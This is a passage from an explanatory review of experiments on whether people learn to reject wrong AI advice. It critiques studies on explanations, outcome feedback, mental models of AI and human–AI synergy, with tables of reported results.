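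People who knew less may have had more to learn, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything. Someone who can identify 55% of these birds will score 6 or more out of 8 about one time in five, and will usually do worse on the next test, while someone with an unlucky first score will usually do better.

Luck could explain nearly all the differences in learning between individuals. If everyone had a 55% chance of being right on each photograph in both tests, the change in score would have a standard deviation of about 2.0, and the actual figure was 1.9 in both groups. An individual's change in score is therefore weak evidence of whether that person learned anything. Averaging over nearly 50 people removes much of this noise, so the comparison between groups can still be informative.

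If the scores are so noisy, it may seem odd that they predict RSR at all. The reason is that the model holds the first-test score constant. Among people with the same first score, those who "learned" more are simply those with higher second scores. The model's coefficients for RSR, 0.05 for learning and 0.08 for the first score, can be rearranged:

0.05 × (second score − first score) + 0.08 × first score = 0.05 × second score + 0.03 × first score

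The finding then means that people who did well on either bird test tended to have higher RSR. That would be true even if nobody had improved, as long as some participants were better at recognising birds from the start. Imagine two people who each score 4 on the first test, one of whom knows the birds well but had bad luck. She scores 6 on the second test and appears to have learned a lot. She also keeps more of her right answers when the AI contradicts her, because she was surer of them all along.

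The result is therefore some evidence that people who know more about a task are better at rejecting wrong advice, but much weaker evidence that learning during the 16 cases improved this ability.

### Which came first

Schemmer and colleagues could randomize who saw examples but not who learned. More attentive participants would probably study the birds more closely and be more reluctant to give up a right answer. Learning could therefore be correlated with RSR even if neither affected the other.

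Another problem is that RSR covers all 16 cases, including the first few, when people had hardly had a chance to learn anything. Schemmer and colleagues didn't compare early cases with late ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone got better at rejecting wrong advice over the session.

The influence could also run the other way. A participant who lets the AI persuade her that a grackle is a crow has studied a mislabelled bird. With half the advice wrong and no feedback, this could happen up to eight times before the second test. People who rejected the wrong advice would avoid this and score better on that test, which would look like learning. The paper describes the model's fit as excellent, although it gives one index as 4.06 where it recommends less than 0.08, perhaps a misprint. Even a good fit can't show which variable influences the other.

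Schemmer and colleagues also ran the model separately for each group to see why learning was not linked to RAIR overall. The table shows the change associated with each one-photograph increase in learning.

| | Advice alone | Advice with examples |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | +8 points (p < 0.01) | +4 points (p = 0.14) |
| RAIR | −6 points (p = 0.08) | +5 points (p = 0.05) |
| Share of advice followed | −3 points (p = 0.02) | about 0 (p = 0.96) |

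Learning was significantly linked to RSR only among people who didn't see examples. If examples helped people reject wrong advice by teaching them about birds, the link should appear among those who did see them. The difference between 8 and 4 points could easily be due to chance in groups this small, so it doesn't show that examples weakened the link. But the significant result for the whole sample depends heavily on people who, on average, learned nothing.

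Among the people who saw only advice, those with better learning scores followed less advice overall. They kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also tended to reject more right advice. They seem to have been more reluctant to accept advice in general, with little sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They argue that without correct labels, participants had almost nothing to learn from and some forgot what the introduction had taught them, so a better learning score in this group may just mean less automation bias.

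Among the people who saw examples, RSR and RAIR both rose with learning while the share of advice followed stayed the same. We would expect this pattern if people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. But the relationship with RSR isn't statistically significant, the one with RAIR barely is, and Schemmer and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They infer that people need to learn a certain amount before learning affects RAIR, and they want a controlled study to confirm the subgroup results.

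They also suggest that examples may have taught people about birds but made them more inclined to follow the AI blindly, so that the two effects partly cancelled out. If so, the direct link between examples and RSR, after accounting for learning, should be negative. The estimate was slightly positive, though not significant. The small sample is enough to explain why the overall difference in RSR wasn't significant.

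The experiment also did not measure whether people learned where this particular AI failed. Schemmer and colleagues mention that examples might also help by improving people's mental model of the AI, but they did not ask participants to predict its errors.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a single study on one task, with a type of explanation that comes with correct labels. They also note that asking for a first answer before showing the advice may have changed how people responded to it.

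### How to test whether learning is the cause

A better experiment would randomly assign what people learn. Researchers could use two sets of lookalike birds, such as four black species and four brown ones. They would teach each participant one set, chosen at random, from labelled photographs without AI. Everyone would then judge new photographs from both sets with the AI's advice but no examples on the screen. Half of the advice on each set would be wrong, and participants wouldn't know how much of it was wrong.

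If knowing the birds helps people reject wrong advice, they should tell wrong advice from right better on the set they studied. If they had only become warier, they would reject more advice on both sets. Differences in attention and talent would matter much less, because the experiment would compare each person's results on one set with their own on the other.

This experiment would show whether knowledge of the task helps, but not whether people gain that knowledge by working with an AI. A second experiment could test that by replacing the lesson with practice. Three groups would practise on the same set of birds, one with the AI's advice and labelled examples, one with the advice alone, and one with the examples alone. All three would then take the same test with AI advice on new photographs. Comparing the two groups that saw examples would show whether the AI's advice added anything to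 what people learned from the examples.

Researchers would also have to count all the wrong advice people rejected, because RSR can stay flat while people learn the task, or fall if they are unsure of their new answers.

These experiments would need more people or more cases per person. If RSR scores varied as much as in the bird experiment, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting the 3.4 points that the model attributes to learning would take about 1,100 per group.

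## Experiments on what people learn from AI explanations

The labelled photographs in the bird experiment are an unusual kind of explanation. Most explanations give reasons for the AI's recommendation. For example, a trainee who reads that melanomas often have ragged edges may remember it and judge the next mole better by herself. Or the reason may just make her more likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

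Bansal and colleagues, who ran the law-test experiment, found in 2020 that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites their study as one of several in which people followed wrong advice that came with an explanation. But an explanation can persuade people and still teach them something, and only a test without the AI can show whether they learned.

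### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three online experiments in which people decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. There were eight facts and three questions on each, mixed together. People answered the first question on each fact without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help again. The third question tested whether they had learned the fact from the help.

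The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, though the instructions described it as right most of the time. For comparison, all participants also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these questions they learned only whether their answer was right, and after others they also read the explanation the AI would have given.

Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

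(later share right − first share right) ÷ (1 − first share right)

Someone who goes from half right to three quarters right scores 0.5. If someone does worse, the formula instead divides the drop by the share they got right at first. Each person had only two or three facts per form of help, and with so few, the average score is above zero even when nobody learns. If everyone had a 70% chance of being right on every question, the average would be about 0.1. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing forms of help.

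| Form of help | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI's recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 2: own answer first, then the AI's recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 3: AI's explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, "right" or "wrong" after answering | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI, "right" or "wrong" and an explanation after answering | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

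People made better decisions while they had any of the three kinds of AI help. But they learned no more from seeing a recommendation with its explanation than from being told whether their answers were right or wrong. They learned about as much from an AI explanation without a recommendation as from reading an explanation after answering on their own.

Gajos and Mamykina think people who see a recommendation can act on it without working through the explanation. Someone given only the explanation, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, still has to work out which meal to choose. This fits Trattner's theory that people learn a rule by trying to apply it.

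The second experiment fits less well. People tried each question before they saw the AI's explanation, but they didn't learn from it. They did learn when they answered alone and read the explanation afterwards, which also meant trying the question first. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to an explanation that comes with feedback on their own answer than to optional information from an AI. People may also have accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation without thinking about the explanation. Earlier research found that answering first reduces overreliance, and Gajos and Mamykina wonder whether this is because it makes people more likely to follow their own judgment. If so, answering first raises RSR without teaching people anything.

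No single experiment compared explanations with and without a recommendation, so the main conclusion depends on comparing different groups of people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid workers. This probably doesn't explain the difference in learning, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with volunteers only and got the same pattern. The effect of the screen design is harder to rule out. People may have learned more in the third experiment partly because green arrows pointed to the explanation, while in the other two they pointed to the recommended answer. The final questions came within minutes, so the experiments don't show how long people remembered the facts.

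These experiments measured people's unaided skill, not their ability to reject wrong advice, because the AI never gave any. Unaided skill doesn't show that someone would reject wrong advice. A person who has learned that avocados are fatty can reject a wrong recommendation about an avocado salad only if she still thinks about the salad after the AI has given her an answer, and the first experiment suggests that people often don't.

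### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. They argue that people fail to learn from ordinary explanations partly because these list the reasons for the AI's answer without addressing what the person was thinking. Their contrastive explanations compare the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have given, and cover only the points where the two differ.

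In their experiment, people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and indoor setting. In the contrastive explanation, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training, and then that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

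Buçinca and colleagues predicted the likely human answer with a simple model trained on the choices of people working without an AI. They took the correct answers from a second model, trained on an exercise scientist's choices. They then used a language model to describe the differences between the two answers in prose.

The analysis included 628 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation or had no AI. Participants judged five characters alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. The figures below for the final five are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

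| Help with the 14 cases | Right afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown after they gave it | 43% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with the answer the AI predicted they would give did better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests). The difference was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. They also did better than people who saw random contrasts, but not significantly (p = 0.09). It is therefore unclear how much correctly predicting the person's mistake matters, since any second option may make people think harder.

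The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with an AI. This probably removed some of the weakest or least attentive participants from those groups, which would make the AI look like a better teacher. The exclusions shouldn't much affect comparisons between types of explanation.

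The group that learned most about exercise followed wrong advice just as often as the group with ordinary explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had wondered whether the contrast would reduce overreliance, because Bansal and colleagues had found that showing an AI's two best answers can do so in some situations. But when the AI was wrong in this experiment, the other option was wrong too, and usually worse, so a person who carefully compared the two would still have picked a wrong answer.

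The 58% also includes some answers that people would have given without the AI. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the incorrect exercise that people were most likely to choose anyway. Most groups didn't answer before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many of these answers there were. The wrong advice did do some harm, because people who received it chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who judged the same cases without an AI.

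People rejected wrong advice about 43% of the time but chose the best of the seven exercises only 14% of the time, so about two thirds of the rejections led to another wrong answer.

This experiment measured unaided skill and the rejection of wrong advice at different times. Overreliance is an average over the 14 cases in which people were still learning, and the final test of unaided skill came afterward. The researchers would have needed another block with AI advice at the end to find out whether the new skill helped people catch errors. The results do show why a gain in unaided skill is poor evidence of a gain in rejecting wrong advice. If the study had reported only the final test, contrastive explanations would have seemed to reduce overreliance.

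A questionnaire at the end asked people how competent they felt and how close they felt to the AI, including how much they trusted it. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. If people can't tell that they have improved, they have little reason to rely on their own judgment more often when they disagree with the AI. Those who felt closer to the AI made more correct decisions with its help but also followed more of its wrong advice, as we would expect if they were simply more willing to accept any advice.

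### When the explanation is wrong

Gajos and Mamykina used explanations that were always true. In real systems, explanations often come from a second model meant to explain the first model's answer, and this second model can also make mistakes. An AI can therefore give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or a wrong answer with an explanation that fits it perfectly.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 136 people identified birds with advice from an AI. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) A short test separated them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 lay workers, who averaged 39%. Each person named 12 birds, and answered again for each one after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was wrong about six of the birds, and half of the explanations were wrong both for those six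 and for the six it got right. Some people got a one-sentence description of the bird as the explanation, while others got three similar photographs without species names.

Morrison and colleagues counted the photographs as a correct explanation if all three showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong. For example, if the AI called a sparrow a wren, three photographs of wrens counted as correct. They counted the photographs as incorrect if at least two showed something else.

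Experts who saw photographs were much worse at resisting wrong advice when the photographs matched it, with an RSR of 29%, compared with 57% when they did not match. Matching photographs also seem to have made experts more willing to accept right advice, with RAIR 16 points higher (p = 0.10). Among lay workers, RAIR was 26 points higher with matching photographs (p = 0.01).

A change that raises RAIR and lowers RSR looks like a shift in people's threshold for accepting advice. Morrison and colleagues suggest that three matching photographs make the AI seem certain, while an odd mixture makes people doubt it. This is persuasion, because how well the photographs match doesn't show whether the AI has named the right bird. Written descriptions had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a mistake in a sentence is less obvious than photographs of three different birds.

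Another possible reason experts resisted wrong advice better when the photographs were incorrect is that some of these photographs showed the right bird. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs beside its answer showed Tennessee warblers. An expert could see that they matched the bird she was identifying and take this as good evidence for keeping her answer.

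The experiment provides very little evidence about how well lay workers keep a right answer. The reported accuracies imply that they named only 46 of 636 birds correctly before seeing any advice, and RSR uses only those of the 46 where the AI was wrong. Their final accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. With photographs, 49% of their final answers were right when the explanations were correct, and 37% were right when the explanations were incorrect.

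Morrison and colleagues measured whether people rejected wrong advice but did not test them afterwards without the AI. Such a test might have shown little learning anyway, because each person saw 12 different bird species and had few chances to apply what they learned about one to the next.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper with 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) warn that lay workers could learn false information about a species from a wrong explanation. Spitzer and colleagues looked for this kind of lasting harm in a separate experiment, where people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and written explanations, and later without the AI. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), wrong explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they worked alone afterwards.

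This suggests that the harm can continue after people stop using the AI. People may have remembered false rules, or they may have learned less because they were given a wrong explanation instead of a true one. Researchers could tell which by checking the mistakes people make. Someone who believed an explanation that all pointed arches are Baroque should later call Gothic churches Baroque, while someone who merely learned nothing should make errors of all kinds.

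Learning false rules would be especially harmful to a person who later has to oversee the AI. If she has learned that a Gothic church's arches are Baroque, she has a reason to agree when the AI calls the church Baroque and a reason to reject the right answer. The architecture experiment measured unaided skill and the joint accuracy of people and AI, neither of which shows how much wrong advice people rejected.

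People can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that describes the AI accurately. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, such as "if this patient weighed five kilos less, the predicted risk would be low". That may be true of the AI's calculation even if losing weight wouldn't protect the patient, because the AI may be relying on a correlation that has some other cause. An experiment in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) suggests that such explanations can change lay people's beliefs about causes without good reason. It measured those beliefs but didn't test whether people reject wrong advice.

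### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and that they help only when they let the person check the AI's answer. Suppose the AI advises the clerk to reject an invoice. If it explains that the total on page 2 doesn't match the order, she can look at page 2. If it explains that the supplier's history contributed 40% of the risk score, she can do little except decide whether to believe it.

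People may learn little from an explanation even when they can check it. Once the clerk has looked at page 2, she knows whether this invoice is wrong, but she may be no better at judging the next one. Learning that avocados contain a lot of fat, by contrast, is useful for many future meals, but someone who doesn't already know it has to take the AI's word for it. That worked well in the nutrition experiments because the AI was always right. If an AI makes mistakes, the explanations people learn the most from could also do the most lasting damage if people can't check them.

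Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, studied what people look at when they can check an explanation. They asked 56 medical students and doctors to decide whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each person judged 24 X-rays with AI advice while wearing glasses that recorded their eye movements. The AI was wrong about six of the X-rays, and participants didn't know how many.

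Half of the participants could open an "evidence card" that listed a region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card gave no diagnosis of its own and no measure of the AI's confidence.

| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the AI's answer and the X-ray, per case | 6.0 | 8.5 |
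| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Accepted the advice without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

With the card, people looked back and forth between the answer and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray, and both effects were larger when the AI was wrong. But they also spent longer on the whole case, so the share of time they gave to the X-ray hardly changed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the extra glances could mean people were checking carefully or were just unsure.

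The extra looking led to few extra rejections, if any. Each group received 168 wrong recommendations, so the percentages amount to 95 rejections with the card and 86 without it. A difference of nine could easily be due to chance, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as evidence that the card improved diagnosis.

An exploratory analysis is a little more encouraging. Han and colleagues counted a case as checked if the person zoomed in on the image, inspected part of it closely or opened the card. In their model, having the card appeared to make people less likely to accept wrong advice without checking, but more likely to accept right advice without checking. The contrast was significant (p = 0.03), and we would expect this pattern if the card helped people tell right advice from wrong. But most rejections in both groups came without any recorded check. People may simply have looked at the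 X-ray and disagreed, so this measure misses a lot of what they do when they catch an error.

Han and colleagues divided the 24 cases into three blocks of eight, with two wrong recommendations in each, but they report the rejection rate only for the whole session. The results therefore don't show whether it changed with practice. A comparison of the first and last blocks would have reliably detected only a large change. With 56 people, each block had 112 wrong recommendations, so the rejection rate would have had to change by about 19 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

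No one took a test without the AI, so the experiment measured how well students rejected wrong advice, not their unaided skill. The students may well have learned something from the card, since it repeatedly described where to look for fluid and what it looks like. If so, they could have read later X-rays better without opening the card, and a final block with the AI but no cards would have shown whether they also caught more of the AI's errors.

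## Experiments that tell people whether the AI was right

An explanation gives a reason for the AI's advice, but a reader may still not know whether the advice was right. With outcome feedback, people learn the correct answer after each decision. If the AI's errors follow a pattern, people who get enough feedback should be able to find it.

### Learning where the AI fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) designed a game in which players only had to learn when to accept an AI's advice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, had to decide which objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object, and the worker could accept it or click a "Compute" button, which gave the right answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and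 earned nothing for using Compute. They saw the result after each choice.

The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. They could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. If p is Marvin's chance of being right about an object, accepting pays when

4p > 16(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 80%.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red ones. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before learning to reject the advice on those too. After one more mistake on a red one, she seems to have realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds. Across all workers, the gap between their actual and possible earnings also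 shrank as the game went on.

Bansal and colleagues found that workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as red squares, accounted for all the AI's errors than when two combinations, such as red squares and small circles, did. Workers generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which meant more possible patterns to consider. The researchers also varied how consistent the errors were.

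| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the pattern | Error rate on other objects | Average payoff for accepting advice on other objects | Share of workers making the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | stayed near 50% |

In the first three versions, workers learned to reject Marvin's wrong advice and accept the right advice, so their discrimination improved. Greater wariness alone would have made them click Compute more often for every kind of object and give up 4 cents each time Marvin was right. Since they had no way to get better at spotting defects, the gain must have come from a better mental model of the AI.

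In the last version, Marvin was still wrong far more often on objects that fit the pattern, but workers hardly improved. A worker who loses 16 cents on an object outside the pattern may abandon a correct rule. She also has less reason to look for the rule, because accepting advice on objects outside the pattern earns her only a cent on average. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Most real AI systems make at least a few errors outside any pattern, so this version may be the closest to ordinary work.

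The learning curves probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, but some of the workers they dropped may have been trying hard without finding the pattern. The game also showed workers the features that mattered, whereas a trainee has to notice the pen ink on a mole before she can suspect that it misleads the AI.

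What people learn this way can mislead them when the AI changes. In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make people do worse even though the new model was more accurate, because it made errors where users had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose 20 of 100 objects are small circles, and Marvin is wrong only about those. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 cents, or 4 cents each. An update then makes Marvin right about small circles but wrong about 10 large squares, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the worker keeps following her old rule, she accepts 70 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and earns 120 cents. Once she learns the new pattern she can earn 360 cents, but she loses 16 cents for each wrong recommendation she accepts while learning it. If the update had instead made Marvin right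 about half of the small circles and changed nothing else, she would still have earned 320 cents with her old rule.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's backward compatibility by how often the new model is right in cases the old one got right. In the example with the large squares, the new model is right in 70 of those 80 cases. They recommend that developers train new versions to avoid new errors in such cases, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat. The losses after an update suggest that people had learned the old model's errors as well as the task.

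### Learning the AI's rule

The assembly-line game prevented people from learning about the task, but at work people can learn about the task and the AI at the same time. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Jiang, Argote and Singh, reports an experiment in which 288 people predicted house prices with AI advice. Some people could see the rule behind the AI's estimates, and some of them were given a simpler rule than others. The rest worked with a black box, an AI whose rule they could not see.

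People who could see the rule, especially a simple one, made better predictions on their own afterwards. People were more likely to give the AI's estimates enough weight when the rule was hidden or more complex. Perhaps people find less to disagree with in a rule they can't see or easily follow.

People can give the AI more weight without getting better at telling when it is wrong. Suppose a house sells for £300,000, and a person estimates £240,000 while the AI estimates £310,000. If she moves 30% of the way towards the AI, her answer is £261,000, and if she moves 70% of the way, it is £289,000. But if the AI estimates £450,000, moving 30% gives £303,000 and moving 70% gives £387,000. Giving every AI estimate more weight will improve her answers on average if the AI is usually closer to the truth than she is, but the AI's worst mistakes will do her more harm. The benefit of the black box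 therefore seems to come from people giving the AI more weight overall, although they may also have become more selective.

The best design depended on people's initial ability. Those with low ability did best when they could see a moderately complex rule, which taught them something about house prices without discouraging them from using the advice. Those with high ability did best with the black box, because they had less to learn about house prices and were more inclined to discount good advice. These results are for joint accuracy, so they don't show which design would best prepare someone to catch a bad estimate.

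Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Learn From Each Other*, also found that people's own skills could improve after working with an AI, in this case at recognising emotions. But the effects of the AI's feedback and of how people and the AI shared the work varied with people's capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to question a first intuition. Certain designs may even have harmed learning for some groups.

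### Judging an AI without feedback

People who never find out whether the AI was right still form opinions about it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether such people judge the AI by how often it agrees with them.

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether any prediction was right. Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases so that most people would be confident about them, though in six of them most people were confidently wrong. Each person got one of three AIs, all equally accurate.

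| AI | Agreed with most people (of 20) | Right (of 20) | Right when most people were wrong (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 14 | 6 |

People tended to feel unsure about the next ten cases, and all three AIs gave identical advice on them. People who had worked with the high-agreement AI were more likely to switch to its answer than people who had worked with the low-agreement one, by about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group also thought their AI was more accurate and more competent.

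Their reliance rose both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, so agreement moved their acceptance threshold. This shift was unhelpful because people relied most on an AI that had repeated all six common mistakes and so could not have corrected any of them. The low-agreement AI was wrong in six cases that most people got right, but a person who knew when to accept its advice could have got all 20 right. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on AIs that share their biases and under-rely on AIs that could make up for those biases.

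A dermatologist without laboratory reports could make the same mistake. She would probably judge the software by whether it agrees with her on the moles that seem obvious to her. If she and the software both mistake a certain type of harmless-looking melanoma for a mole, each new case would make her trust the software more.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that their AI's overall accuracy was either 50% or 80%. People who heard the higher number followed the AI more often on the remaining cases, where the advice was again identical for everyone. How often the AI had agreed with people earlier no longer had a significant effect. The patterns were similar for right and wrong advice, so the overall score also moved the threshold for following the AI. It corrected people's general opinion of the AI but gave them no way to tell which recommendations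 to reject, because they would have needed to know how individual cases turned out.

A third experiment suggests that people also consider how sure they were when they disagreed with the AI. Confident disagreements made them rely on the AI less than unsure ones did, but only if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were confident about. This result is less secure than the other two because Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 people who had agreed with the AI on at most eight of the first 12 cases. They did this because the four groups had agreed with the AI at different rates, but selecting people by their behaviour during the experiment can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

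### Drawing the wrong lesson from errors

Even when people see the AI's errors, they may conclude too much from them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People were less willing to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

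This is an extreme case of a moved threshold, and it can look like progress. A dermatologist who goes back to using only her own judgement after one bad mistake by the AI will reject more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. She hasn't learned anything about moles or about which of the AI's answers to doubt.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. But to reject wrong advice, they would also need to know which forecasts to modify.

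People may also misjudge where the AI will fail next. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, which they call human projection. This misleads people about an AI that can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, although it is a sensible way to judge a person, since a student who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus.

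Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether the AI solved it. But for every 10-percentage-point drop in the share of people who solved a problem, participants expected the AI's chance of success to be about 3 points lower. When predicting a human's success, they expected it to be 6.5 points lower. They lowered their expectations of the AI more after seeing it fail at an easy problem than after seeing it fail at a hard one.

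Enough feedback should correct this mistake if people learn from it. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI. Half of the problems were easy for humans and half were hard, and colours marked the two types. After each decision, participants learned whether the human or AI they had picked solved the problem.

| | Human's success rate | AI's success rate |
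|---|---|---|
| Easy for humans | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for humans | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. But someone who projects will struggle to reach that conclusion, because if the AI does much better than humans on the hard problems, she infers that it must be more able overall and therefore better on the easy ones too. To test whether a humanlike presentation encourages this inference, Dreyfuss and Raux showed half of the participants an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. They described the AI to the other half as a black box.

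At the end, participants chose whether to use the human or the AI for ten more problems of each type. In the humanlike group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice. In the black-box group, 15% chose the AI for everything and 73% made the best choice. The black-box description made people better at telling where the AI was worth using. If it had only lowered trust in general, some people would also have stopped using the AI on the hard problems, but the share making other wrong choices was about the same in both groups (11% and 12%). This is a form of discrimination, although participants judged types of problem and never saw the AI's answer before deciding.

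Projection is probably not the only reason so many people chose badly after 60 rounds. The human was only slightly better than the AI on easy problems, so if a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to each, the AI would do at least as well as the human about 30% of the time by luck. Participants also had little incentive to choose well, because using the AI for everything lost them only about one right answer in the final 20 problems. But luck and weak incentives were the same for both groups, so they don't explain the difference between them.

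Projection can also make people give up on a good AI. In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 905 current or expecting parents saw mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot. All the wrong answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings that a person might have made and others were bizarre. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to fit it, or one about baby food. The bizarre answers reduced trust more, and 39% of the parents who had seen them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The strange mistakes had made these parents warier of all the chatbot's advice, most of which is highly useful.

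*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people never formed a full picture of an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses. They expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against it. The workers who learned Marvin's errors had an easier job because they had no reason to expect Marvin to do well or badly on small circles.

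### Feedback across 74 studies

Few experiments on AI advice tell people how their cases turned out. To compare those that do with those that don't, researchers can express human–AI synergy as Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the person with the AI − average score of the better of the two alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

with a small adjustment for sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.30 means that the person with the AI scores 3 points below whichever of the two is better alone.

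*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such effect sizes and found an average g of −0.23. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find and add new studies, puts the average at −0.35.

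These averages might reflect how the experiments were designed more than how well people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

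Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. The table shows their estimates of g, each with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

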